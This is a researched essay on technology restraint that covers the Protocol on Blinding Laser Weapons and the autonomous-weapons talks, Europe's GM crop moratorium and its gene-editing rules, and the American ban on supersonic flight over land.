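The opportunity for a protocol on blinding lasers came in 1993, when France asked for a conference to review the convention, mainly to tighten its rules on landmines. Sweden had to press hard to keep open the possibility of a protocol on anything else. By January 1995, 25 countries supported one on blinding lasers, and only the United States opposed having one at all. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* quotes the American delegate, Michael Matheson, as saying that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". The conference was likely to require consensus, so American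 opposition could have blocked the protocol.

Within eight months the American government had changed its mind. The ICRC had published a brochure with a picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and medical and veterans' associations had joined its campaign. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published a report on ten active or dormant American programmes. The report and the press coverage prompted a high-level review in the Defense Department. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, in favour of a ban. On 1 September Perry announced that his department prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and would support negotiations. Doswald-Beck was not a neutral observer, but the timing supports her view that the campaign changed American policy.

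The Norinco leaflet also helped the campaign by persuading officials elsewhere that the weapons were real and would spread to many armies. China had not said whether it would support a ban, and its delegate did not agree to negotiate until the talks opened in Vienna on 26 September.

The chairman set aside four half-days for lasers, and members adopted Protocol IV on 13 October. The landmine talks at the same conference broke down, and governments did not agree on new rules for mines until the following May. The same governments negotiated both subjects, but armies already owned millions of mines and had plans that relied on them, while none yet relied on blinding lasers.

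### What the protocol bans

The first article of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids members to use laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision", or to transfer them to anyone. Unenhanced vision means the naked eye, or an eye with glasses or contact lenses.

Negotiators disagreed about the word "specifically". The Americans thought it covered a weapon even if blinding was only one of its functions, while the French took it to mean "exclusively" and the British preferred "primarily". At the ICRC's urging, the final text spells out the American interpretation, so a manufacturer cannot escape the ban by giving the weapon a second use. The ban still depends on the purpose of the design, so it does not cover a laser that can blind people equally well but that engineers built for something else.

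| Type of laser | Position under Protocol IV |
|---|---|
| Weapon designed to blind people permanently | Members may not use or transfer it, but may develop, make and keep it |
| Range-finder or target marker that blinds someone by accident | Allowed, if the armed forces take feasible precautions |
| Laser used against sensors and optical equipment | Allowed, even if it incidentally blinds someone |
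| Dazzler, which blinds people temporarily | Not banned |
| High-energy laser that burns through drones or missiles | Not banned |

An earlier draft would have prohibited deliberate blinding with any laser. Britain and the United States objected that a soldier who blinded someone by accident with a range-finder might face war-crimes charges. Britain said the draft would force it to restrict ordinary lasers, making other weapons less accurate. A German delegate replied that the conference should worry about potential victims rather than potential war criminals, but Britain and the United States largely got their way. The second article puts the duty on governments instead of individual soldiers, and requires them to take "all feasible precautions", including training, to avoid blinding people.

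The third article's exemption for lasers used against optical equipment is the most awkward part. A laser can destroy an electronic sensor without hurting anyone, but aiming one at a person looking through binoculars blinds the person and leaves the binoculars intact. Doswald-Beck argues that the exemption does not cover this, because such blinding would be deliberate. Her reading is sensible, but an army that wanted to use its lasers this way could still cite the exemption.

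Ten countries wanted to ban production too. Four countries objected that a production ban would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. The chairman agreed that it would need intrusive inspections. Austria also proposed that members promise to consult one another about compliance problems, and India strongly supported this, but delegates ran out of time for that as well.

Even the definition of blindness was a compromise. It requires eyesight worse than 20/200, meaning a person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can see at 200. An eye specialist told delegates that this scale measures blurring, as from cataracts, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. Several delegations insisted on a number anyway, to help establish whether someone had broken the rules. The test also applies to both eyes together, so on a literal reading it would not cover a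 weapon that blinded only one eye.

### What governments gave up

The ban had to be worded narrowly to win agreement, since Perry had called lasers "absolutely vital to our modern military" in the same statement that accepted a ban. Governments kept every laser they relied on. In the case of germ weapons, sceptics argue that governments ban only weapons of low military value. That argument applies to blinding lasers too, because a soldier with a clear view of an enemy's eyes could usually shoot him anyway.

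The United States did, however, give up a weapon that the protocol arguably allowed. On 5 October 1995 the Defense Department ordered the army to cancel its rifle-mounted laser, which was officially meant to target optical equipment rather than eyes. Norinco also seems to have withdrawn its device from the market.

Militaries also had a selfish reason for restraint. Blinding lasers would have been light, easy to copy and, by the ICRC's estimate, no more expensive than an ordinary rifle. The experts who met in 1991 thought rich countries would have them to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* suggests that the prospect of the weapons spreading helped convince militaries they would be better off if nobody had them than if everybody did. This suggestion has some support from the time, since officials at a Pentagon briefing on the cancelled laser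 talked about stopping the spread of "a new and dangerous weapon". Matthew Meselson had made much the same argument about germ weapons in the 1960s.

### Compliance and newer lasers

The protocol came into force in July 1998, and by 2024 the United Nations listed 109 parties. In 2015 Human Rights Watch wrote that nobody had produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict, even in countries that had not joined. This looks too strong on production, since Norinco reportedly made about twenty of its devices before stopping in 2000. The claim about use is more plausible, as there is still no well-documented case of an army fighting with a weapon built to blind. But the protocol gives nobody the power to check what governments make or keep.

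But dazzling has become fairly common. American troops in Iraq used green lasers to warn drivers approaching checkpoints, and accidentally injured some of their own soldiers' eyes. In 2018 the United States accused Chinese personnel in Djibouti of pointing lasers at its aircraft and slightly injuring two airmen. The Philippines said in 2023 that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded crew members on a Philippine ship. China denied both accusations. In November 2025 Britain said that a Russian spy ship had aimed lasers at the pilots of a patrol aircraft.

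None of these incidents clearly broke the protocol, because it covers only weapons designed to blind permanently. But Doswald-Beck notes that any laser that blinds someone temporarily at one range will blind permanently at a closer one. A government can therefore own a laser that it calls a dazzler but that can cause the permanent blindness the protocol was meant to prevent.

In the 2020s armies and navies also began to acquire much more powerful lasers. Israel's Iron Beam, which its armed forces received in December 2025, destroys rockets and drones by heating them. Britain plans to put a similar weapon, DragonFire, on a destroyer from 2027, and the US Navy has tested one called HELIOS at sea. Countries that have joined the protocol may build and use these weapons, but they have to take precautions because light reflected from a target could injure the eyes of people nearby. The ban has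 done almost nothing to slow military lasers in general, and its supporters never intended it to, as Sweden said in 1994.

### The comparison with autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon uses sensor data to select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons first discussed these weapons in 2013. Two years later Human Rights Watch urged them to follow the laser precedent. It argued that both weapons offended the public conscience, threatened civilians and would spread to governments and armed groups that ignore the laws of war. It also argued that existing law was unclear in both cases and that a specific ban would settle the matter. Just as the laser protocol did not restrict range-finders or eye surgery, a ban on autonomous weapons need not affect self-driving cars or remote-controlled drones.

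Human Rights Watch admitted two important differences between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. A blinding laser is one type of weapon, while "autonomous weapon" describes a broad class. Autonomous weapons might also transform warfare, which blinding lasers would not have changed very much. Human Rights Watch thought this made a ban more urgent, but it also makes a ban much harder to get, because governments have more to lose by agreeing. Within weeks, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof criticised the comparison in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). She agreed that new regulation was needed but said that the group had failed to address crucial distinctions between the two bans.

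The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference, which they hold every five years. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of that year. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots campaign, asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

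About 100 countries supported legally binding rules on "killer robots", but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The conference ended with an agreement to spend two more years developing rules that may or may not be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that members settled for the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate".

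Campaigners blamed the consensus rule, which lets any one of the 128 members block a decision. But the laser protocol also needed consensus, and in 1995 the United States, its main opponent, changed its position. The United States gave up little by doing so, because negotiators could ban lasers designed to blind people without restricting those used for range-finding, targeting and missile defence.

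With autonomous weapons the objectionable part *is* the useful part. Armies want machines that can choose targets without a person because such machines react faster and keep working when an enemy jams their radio link. Many warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, so a broad definition would cover equipment that navies depend on. A narrow one would be hard to apply, because a drone that asks for permission before it attacks may need only a software change to stop asking. (People who want to restrict dangerous AI face a similar problem of definition.)

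The chance to act before autonomous weapons are used is also disappearing. Activists cited in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, say that armed drones capable of striking targets independently have already appeared in a few conflict zones, though not yet on a large scale. If the talks fail, willing countries could write their own treaty outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because they feared Russia.

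## Genetically modified crops in Europe

European countries have kept genetically modified (GM) crops off almost all of their farmland since the 1990s. Unlike germ weapons and blinding lasers, these crops were an ordinary commercial product with eager buyers elsewhere. For the first six years, no European law authorised the halt. Scott Alexander wrote in a 2022 essay that Europe's ban had effectively stopped the industry. This is roughly true of growing the crops in Europe, but farmers elsewhere kept planting more of them.

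### What the crops do

A GM crop contains DNA that scientists have added or altered in a laboratory. Nearly all commercial GM crops are herbicide-tolerant, insect-resistant or both. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Insect-resistant crops, often called Bt crops, make a protein, originally from a soil bacterium, that poisons certain caterpillars and beetles when they eat the plant. Farmers mainly grow GM soya, maize, cotton and rapeseed. Hardly any GM varieties of wheat, Europe's biggest crop, are on the market.

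Farmers began planting GM crops on a large scale in 1996, and by 2023 these crops covered about 206 million hectares worldwide. The European Union (EU) had roughly 50,000 of those hectares, or about one in 4,000, all in Spain and Portugal. The only GM crop grown there was MON 810, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998.

### How approvals stopped

Under a 1990 directive, a company that wanted to sell a GM crop applied to the authorities of one member state. If they were satisfied and no other member objected, the company could sell it throughout the EU. If another member objected, the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted a decision and put it to a committee of national officials and then, if the committee did not approve it, to ministers. Either group needed a qualified majority to approve it. In the late 1990s that meant 62 of 87 votes, which were divided among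 the member states loosely by population. If ministers neither approved nor rejected the draft, the Commission could approve the crop itself.

The EU had authorised 18 GM organisms by October 1998, when it approved two carnations, according to a chronology from the campaign site GMWatch (2004). Approvals then stopped. Environment ministers met for 20 hours in June 1999, and *EU agrees on tougher GM food control* (Castle, 1999) reported that they rejected a French request for a formal moratorium after Britain objected that it would be illegal. France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg instead declared that they would block every new approval until the EU had rules on labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Together they had 30 votes, and 26 were enough to block an approval. Six other governments promised to take a thoroughly precautionary approach. One diplomat told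 Castle that there would be a moratorium, but that governments could not say "we are not going to apply the law".

The Commission could act when ministers were deadlocked, so the blocking minority could keep the halt going only because the Commission chose not to. In 1997 it had approved a Bt maize that most governments opposed, and Austria and Luxembourg promptly banned the maize at home. Such bans were supposed to last three months, but BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, reported that they stayed in place much longer because the Commission could not get the other members to back lifting them. After that, the Commission had little reason to force through more approvals.

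Governments were responding to a public that no longer trusted official assurances about food. British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, and in March 1996 they announced that BSE, or "mad cow disease", had probably spread to people and killed some of them. The first American cargoes of GM soya reached Europe that autumn, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary beans. Shoppers were hearing similar assurances about the soya, although it had nothing to do with BSE. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the imports, and activists in Britain and France tore up trial fields.

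Supermarkets quickly gave in to the campaigns against GM food. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own products in 1998, and most of its larger rivals followed in 1999. Two of those rivals had been selling GM tomato paste since 1996. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary paste, and they sold about 1.8 million cans before dropping it. Many shoppers had therefore been willing to buy GM food before the campaigns peaked. But the GM traits in soya and maize mostly benefited farmers and seed companies, and shoppers got the same cooking oil as before. Supermarkets therefore lost very little by dropping these ingredients, and no chain wanted to be the last. Approvals had stopped before most of the chains acted, so the withdrawals strengthened the halt but did not start it.

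The EU agreed a new directive in December 2000, but the blocking governments would not lift the moratorium until they had also seen proposals on labelling and tracing, according to GMWatch's *EU says GMO "ban" to stay until at least mid-2001*. The Commission produced these in July 2001, but BioWorld reported that ministers still refused to lift the moratorium that October. In February 2003 the health commissioner tried again to have it lifted, since ministers had by then approved the labelling rules. According to Just Food, Germany, France, Greece, Belgium, Luxembourg and Austria replied that the European Parliament had not yet approved them.

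The labelling rules came into effect in April 2004. A month later the Commission approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn, Bt-11, after both the committee and the ministers had failed to decide (Scott, *Euro GM moratorium ends*). The Commission ended the moratorium with a power it had held all along. The approval allowed companies to sell the sweetcorn as food, but not to grow it in Europe.

### The rules that followed

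| Year | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Directive on releasing GM organisms | Approvals last ten years at most, and companies must monitor their products after sale |
| 2003 | Two regulations on food, feed and traceability | The European Food Safety Authority assesses applications; sellers must label products and keep records |
| 2015 | Opt-out directive | Members may ban growing an approved crop for reasons other than safety |
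| 2018 | Court of Justice ruling | Gene-edited plants fall under the GM rules |

A food needs a label if GM material makes up more than 0.9 per cent of any ingredient, or if a smaller amount was added on purpose. This applies even to refined oil that contains no detectable DNA, so inspectors depend on paperwork as well as tests. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed need no label.

The exemption for animal products matters a great deal because the EU imports about 30 million tonnes of soya beans and soya meal a year, mainly for feed. Most of it comes from Brazil, Argentina and the United States, where nearly all soya is GM. Doing without it would have been very expensive for Europe's livestock farmers. Europeans therefore eat meat, eggs and dairy from animals fed on GM crops every day, though Europe grows hardly any GM crops itself. Governments restricted the growing of GM crops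 and required labels on GM food, which cost them little, but kept approving imports of GM feed.

Before 2015, a government that wanted to ban an approved crop had to produce new evidence of a risk. Several governments banned MON 810 or other crops anyway. Parltrack, a database of EU legislation, records that the food safety authority found no new scientific evidence in Hungary's case against MON 810 that would justify a ban. But when the Commission tried to overturn a group of national bans in June 2005, 22 of the 25 members voted against it, Lab Online reported in *EU ministers uphold sovereign right to ban GMOs*. The 2015 directive made such bans easier to defend by accepting reasons such as land use, farm policy and economic effects. Seventeen countries and parts of two others used it within months. The Commission hoped that governments that could opt out would stop obstructing crops that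 other members wanted, but the EU has approved no new GM crop for cultivation since.

The 2018 ruling concerned an exemption in the directive. For decades, breeders have used radiation or chemicals to cause thousands of random mutations in seeds, then kept the best plants. The directive exempts these plants because the methods have a long safety record. The court held that newer methods such as CRISPR did not qualify. A breeder therefore needed GM approval to make one chosen change, even though plants with thousands of random changes were exempt. The rule was hard to enforce because laboratories often cannot tell a small edit from a natural mutation.

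Opposition from consumers and buyers can't fully explain the absence of GM crops in Europe. Plaintiffs in a recent lawsuit, who oppose the crops, call it the main reason in a statement published in GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*. But French farmers planted about 20,000 hectares of MON 810 in 2007, and stopped when their government banned it the next year. In Spain, where the crop stayed legal, farmers in areas with bad insect damage still sell it to feed mills.

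### What Europe gave up

The most cited estimate of the benefits is a 2014 meta-analysis by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim, two agricultural economists in Germany. They combined 147 studies that used farm surveys or field trials to compare GM soya, maize or cotton with conventional varieties. On average, GM crops raised yields by 22 per cent and farmers' profits by 68 per cent, and cut chemical pesticide use by 37 per cent.

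Europe could not have expected gains this large. Yields rose by about 25 per cent for insect-resistant crops but only 9 per cent for herbicide-tolerant ones, and the gains were 14 percentage points higher in developing countries than in rich ones. Many of the studies covered cotton in India and China, where farmers had been losing much of their crop to caterpillars. Insect resistance raises yields only by reducing such losses, so it adds little where the pest is rare or already well controlled, as in much of northern Europe. The farm surveys may also overstate the gains if the farmers who adopted GM seed were better at farming, though field trials avoid this problem.

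In 2011, Julian Park and colleagues at the University of Reading estimated how much European farmers were losing by not growing GM crops. They took the extra profit per hectare that GM varieties of five crops had produced elsewhere and applied it to the European land where pests or weeds would make those varieties worth growing. The estimated loss was between €443 million and €929 million a year, less than 0.3 per cent of the value of the EU's farm output at the time.

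In 2022, Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim published a higher estimate of the harm to the climate. They estimated that if Europe grew GM crops as widely as the United States does, emissions would fall by 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, or 7.5 per cent of the emissions from European farming. Nearly all of this reduction depends on three assumptions: Europe would get higher yields, it would therefore import less food, and farmers abroad would then clear less forest. The first two are plausible, but the third depends on how farmers and governments abroad respond, which nobody can observe directly. The yield gains also came from the earlier meta-analysis, so the study does not independently support it.

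### The critics' case

Critics reply that averages over all GM crops hide the effects of herbicide tolerance, the trait they object to most. In the meta-analysis, the fall in pesticide use came entirely from insect-resistant crops. Charles Benbrook, an American agricultural economist, estimated in 2012 that herbicide-tolerant crops had added 239 million kilograms to American herbicide use since 1996, partly because weeds evolved resistance to glyphosate and farmers sprayed more. His estimate depended on his assumptions about what farmers would otherwise have done. Edward Perry and colleagues later found, from surveys of thousands of American farms, that farmers who grew glyphosate-tolerant soya used 28 per cent more herbicide than those who grew other soya, while farmers who grew insect-resistant maize used 11 per cent less insecticide. The weight of a chemical is a poor guide to its harm,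 and glyphosate is less toxic than many of the herbicides it replaced.

The best European evidence on how GM crops affect wildlife came from British trials between 1999 and 2003. Researchers split about 60 fields of each crop in two, and sowed one half with a herbicide-tolerant variety and the other with a conventional one. In beet and spring rapeseed, the GM halves had fewer weeds, weed seeds, bees and butterflies. In maize they had more, though many of the conventional plots had received atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the EU later banned. The trials therefore supported the worry about wildlife for two of the three crops, but the harm came from better weed control, which any effective herbicide could produce.

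Another complaint is that companies patent GM seeds and forbid farmers to save them for the next year. Four firms now sell more than half of the world's commercial seed. Klümper and Qaim's profit figures already subtract the higher price of GM seed, so farmers still gained on average, but they also became more dependent on a few suppliers. In *European Communities*, a legal and economic analysis of the trade dispute over GM crops, Howse and Horn point out that the companies also hold much of the information regulators need to judge the risks, which would be a reason for distrust even if every product were safe.

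Some people do not want to eat GM food, for ethical or religious reasons or because they dislike the industry. Labels let them avoid it, but pollen and shared machinery can spread GM material into other farmers' crops. These objections are not evidence that the food is dangerous, and a large 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no sign that GM foods on the market were less safe to eat than others. If Europe did resist a tempting technology, it did so largely because of a health risk that has not appeared.

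### The trade dispute

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles disputes between its members. One WTO agreement lets governments choose how much to protect their citizens from risks in food, but requires them to base their measures on science and complete approval procedures "without undue delay". American officials estimated that their farmers were losing about $300 million a year in maize exports.

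The WTO panel rejected the EU's claim that there was no moratorium. According to a WTO summary (2006), the panel found a *de facto* moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, when the panel was set up, and undue delay for 24 of the 27 products at issue. It also found that none of the national bans rested on an adequate risk assessment, since the EU's own scientists had already judged the products safe.

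The complainants won the case, but the ruling changed little. The moratorium had ended two years earlier. A finding of undue delay obliges a government only to reach a decision, which can be a refusal. The ruling also could not force supermarkets to stock GM food. *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, by the Oakland Institute, an American think tank critical of industrial farming, noted that the complainants had not challenged the EU's GM law itself, so strict approval rules and the power to ban particular products survived.

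Canada settled with the EU in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, in return for regular talks. At a meeting summarised by the WTO (2010), the EU said it had authorised 34 GM products since the panel began, nearly all of them for import. The United States replied that the EU had approved nothing since August. The United States never imposed sanctions, and its trade office, USTR, still lists the dispute as pending on its page *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. Howse and Horn noticed that the panel had left open the possibility that a measure with aims other than protection from health and environmental risks might be legal under different trade agreements that require no scientific basis. The reasons that the 2015 directive accepts for national bans are largely of this kind.

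### Planting elsewhere

The area planted with GM crops worldwide almost tripled during the moratorium, from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004. Brazil and India became major growers, and China began approving GM maize and soya for commercial planting in the 2020s. Some of the research also left Europe. In 2012 the German company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina and stopped developing GM crops meant only for European farmers.

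Europe had some influence abroad as a customer. Monsanto shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat in 2004, partly because North American farmers feared that buyers in Europe and Japan would reject their whole harvest. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, the United States argued at the WTO that the moratorium had led some developing countries to restrict GM trade and research. Zambia, for example, refused GM maize as food aid during a severe food shortage in 2002, citing concerns about health and its exports to Europe. European caution may have harmed people there, though Zambia's government made its own decision.

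Most of the harms that Europeans feared, such as unsafe food and stray pollen, depend on what people grow or sell locally, so a region can avoid them on its own, unlike the harms of a technology whose accidents cross borders. Growing GM crops also gave other countries no power over Europe. European farmers lost a little income to competitors, which their governments could accept.

### The new rules on gene editing

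European governments grew less satisfied with this arrangement as gene editing spread. Argentina, the United States, Japan and England adopted lighter rules for edited plants than for older GM crops. In July 2023 the Commission proposed lighter rules for the EU as well, and Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on 4 December 2025. Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026) reports that Parliament adopted the regulation on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions.

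The regulation covers two methods. Targeted mutagenesis changes DNA that the plant already has, and cisgenesis adds DNA from plants that breeders could have crossed with it. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* describes the law's two categories of plants. A plant counts as NGT-1 (the letters stand for "new genomic techniques") if its changes are few and simple enough that conventional breeding could have produced them. Once officials verify this, the law treats it like a conventional plant, except that its seed carries a label. Food made from it does not. More heavily altered plants count as NGT-2 and stay under the GM rules, which let member states ban cultivation.

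Parliament insisted that herbicide-tolerant plants and plants that make insecticides can never count as NGT-1. So the EU has relaxed its rules for newer uses, such as wheat with less gluten or potatoes that resist disease, but kept them for the two traits that started the dispute. Organic farmers may not use plants from either NGT category. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the law does not cover animals or microbes.

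Greece helped lead the 1999 moratorium, but its governing party's members of the European Parliament voted for the regulation, according to the Greek news report *Η Σλοβακία δείχνει τον δρόμο για τα μεταλλαγμένα* ("Slovakia shows the way on GM") by Dnews. Austria still voted against it. BIO AUSTRIA (2026), which represents the country's organic farmers, complains that shoppers will no longer be able to tell which food comes from edited plants.

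Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, announced a legal challenge in September 2026, saying that nobody knew what the plants might do to people. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reported later that month that the Court of Justice had registered the case. Eight companies and four farming associations have sued separately. Their lawyer, Gerd Winter, told the German newspaper taz (*Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen*, "Genetically modified plants") that counting altered DNA letters is misleading, because a small change can have a large effect. He is right about the biology, but small random mutations can also have large effects, and breeders have sold plants with random mutations for decades without GM approval. His clients must also persuade the court that private parties may bring such a case, which Slovakia does not have to do.

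Neither lawsuit automatically suspends the law. It came into force on 16 July 2026, but the European Commission says edited plants remain under the old GM rules until 17 July 2028. Before then, the Commission has to decide what breeders must submit to prove that a plant belongs in NGT-1.

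## Supersonic flight over land

In 1971 the United States stopped funding the development of a supersonic airliner, although Britain, France and the Soviet Union were already test-flying theirs. Governments wanted these aircraft for prestige as much as for profit, which was never true of GM crops. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over its territory. The ban has lasted more than fifty years, but for most of that time hardly anyone had an airliner capable of supersonic flight.

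### The boom and the people under it

An aircraft creates pressure waves that travel at the speed of sound. When it flies faster than that speed, known as Mach 1, it outruns the waves and they pile up into shock waves. These usually merge on the way down into two, one from the nose and one from the tail, which people on the ground hear as a double bang. The shock waves trail behind the aircraft in a cone for as long as it stays supersonic. Everybody in a wide strip under the route, which engineers call a boom carpet, therefore hears the boom, not just those near the place where the aircraft passed Mach 1.

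NASA's *Quieting the Boom*, a history of sonic boom research, describes a B-58 bomber that flew from Los Angeles to New York and back in March 1962. Its boom hit a strip 20 to 40 miles wide across the country, frightening people and breaking windows. Between 1956 and 1968, the Air Force received 38,831 claims for boom damage and accepted 14,006 of them at least in part. Airlines would have made such flights every day. At the population density of the time, each coast-to-coast flight would have exposed roughly 3 to 7 million people to the boom for the benefit of fewer than 300 passengers.

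The Federal Aviation Agency (FAA, now the Federal Aviation Administration) wanted to know how much noise from sonic booms the public would tolerate. For its first long test, it chose Oklahoma City, where one in four jobs was in aircraft manufacturing. According to Slate's *Oklahoma City sonic boom tests terrified residents in 1964* (2014), the FAA didn't ask residents or elected officials, and the Chamber of Commerce held a dinner to celebrate. People made 655 complaints in the first week.

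From February to July 1964, military aircraft made 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City, at a planned rate of eight a day and never at night. *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reported what residents thought of them. Borsky's team at the National Opinion Research Center interviewed almost 3,000 adults three times each. They presented it as a general survey about living in the area, so that people would not exaggerate or hide their feelings about the booms. The pressure figures below are in pounds per square foot (psf) and are for the ground directly under the flight path.

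| Period | Average boom | Seriously annoyed | Could accept eight booms a day indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 11 weeks | 1.13 psf | 37% | Over 90% |
| Next 8 weeks | 1.23 psf | 44% | 81% |
| Last 7 weeks | 1.60 psf | 56% | 73% |

By the end, about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the booms. Borsky attributed most of the growing annoyance to the stronger booms, but people had also been hearing them for longer, and the test could not separate the two effects. The share would probably have been higher in the country as a whole. Among residents who thought the airliner was essential, the local booms were necessary and the damage was imaginary, 92 per cent could still accept the booms at the end, compared with 57 per cent of those who believed none of these things. Oklahoma City's economy depended on aviation, so the first group was presumably larger there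 than in most places.

Residents filed 4,530 damage claims, according to a commentary printed with Borsky's report. Over 40 per cent believed the booms had damaged their homes, but engineers found no significant damage in the test houses they monitored. An FAA official and the head of a scientific committee on the subject, who wrote the commentary, asked how large a majority would have to find the booms acceptable before the government could call them acceptable to the public, a question the survey could not settle. A quarter of the people under a single coast-to-coast route would have been about a million or more.

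### Congress leaves the race

President Kennedy committed the government to a supersonic transport, or SST, in 1963, after Britain and France agreed to build Concorde. Manufacturers said from the start that they could not build one without federal money. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter on scientists' role in the dispute, puts spending by 1971 at nearly a billion dollars. Boeing's design was meant to carry well over 200 passengers at almost three times the speed of sound, and airlines had reserved 122 delivery slots.

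Opponents objected to the sonic boom, the roar at take-off, the cost, and the possibility that exhaust would damage the ozone layer. In 1969 a panel of President Nixon's advisers, led by the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended that the government withdraw, and Garwin later testified publicly against the aircraft. The Senate voted to cut off funding in December 1970, but a compromise kept the programme going until March 1971.

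On 18 March 1971 the House of Representatives deleted $134 million for supersonic transport prototypes. *SST I* (1971), from the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, gives the vote as 217 to 204. Time's *How the SST Died* reported that Nixon telephoned a wavering senator before the Senate vote and that his vice president stood ready to break a tie. On 24 March the Senate refused to restore the money by 51 votes to 46, according to the roll-call database Voteview (*Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23*).

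The House reversed its decision on 12 May, by 201 votes to 195, according to Voteview. Nixon congratulated its members and, in a statement published by The American Presidency Project, repeated a pledge that no airliner would go into production until all environmental concerns had been satisfied. But Boeing had by then said that restarting the work would cost hundreds of millions of dollars more, and a week later the Senate refused again, by 58 to 37, according to Voteview. After a stoppage of less than two months, the programme had become much harder to revive.

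By cancelling its supersonic airliner, the United States lost the money it had already spent, thousands of jobs at Boeing and its suppliers, and some prestige, but not much of a market. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for only about seven months, in 1977 and 1978. Britain and France built twenty Concordes, of which fourteen went into service, all with their own national airlines, and taxpayers never recovered the development cost. Boeing meanwhile sold subsonic jumbo jets worldwide. Concorde's builders gained experience of working together, which may have helped Airbus later, but that benefit is hard to measure.

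Congress's refusal to subsidise a supersonic airliner is a clear case of a great power dropping out of a technological race while its rivals were ahead. It is less clear that Congress resisted a temptation, since private investors would not pay for the aircraft themselves. Concorde also did not threaten American security, so coming last mostly caused embarrassment.

### The ban and the economics

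The FAA proposed a ban on civil supersonic flight over land in 1970 and adopted it in 1973. The agency's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), which proposes replacing the rule, recounts this history. The rule barred civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 in the United States without special permission, which in practice the FAA gave only for tests. In 1978 the FAA also banned airliners flying offshore from causing sonic booms on the American coast, because Concorde had been doing so.

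Boeing's supersonic airliner was cancelled before the ban, though its opponents already knew a ban was likely. The ban also wasn't the main reason Concorde sold so badly. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it in January 1973, before the ban was final and before that autumn's oil shock, which roughly quadrupled the price of crude. Concorde burned about as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a jumbo jet did, with about a quarter as many passengers. By the end of its service, a return ticket between London and New York cost around $10,000. Fox Business' *Faster-than-sound passenger flights could soon return to US skies* attributes Concorde's retirement in 2003 to costs, maintenance and the loss of passengers after a fatal crash in 2000.

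Concorde was always allowed to fly at full speed over the ocean, and two airlines were enough to serve that market. This is the best evidence that supersonic travel would have stayed small without any ban. But the ban also worsened the economics. Closing the land routes reduced the number of aircraft manufacturers could hope to sell, which spread development costs over fewer aircraft and gave manufacturers less of the practice that makes later aircraft cheaper.

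Any estimate of what supersonic routes over land might have been worth depends almost entirely on guesses. American airlines carry about 850 million domestic passengers a year. If a tenth of them fly far enough to save a useful amount of time, and 2 per cent of that tenth would pay $200 extra for a supersonic flight, the extra fares come to $340 million a year. If 10 per cent of that tenth would pay $1,000 extra, the total is $8.5 billion. Extra fuel might cost $150 a passenger, which would take three-quarters of the lower figure but only 15 per cent of the higher one. More expensive aircraft and maintenance could easily use up the rest of the lower figure. The loss could therefore be anything from nothing to several billion dollars a year at today's traffic, and it was much smaller in 1973, when American airlines carried only about 200 million people. These estimates don't subtract the harm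 to people under the routes, which would have been considerable with the aircraft of the time.

### A limit on speed instead of noise

The 1973 rule was meant to protect people from sonic booms, but it limited speed, so even a silent supersonic aircraft would have been barred from flying supersonically over land. If the rule had limited the noise reaching the ground, the manufacturer of a quiet enough aircraft could have sold it for routes closed to louder competitors. In general, a rule that restricts a harm gives companies a reason to reduce it, which a rule that restricts an input (here speed) does not.

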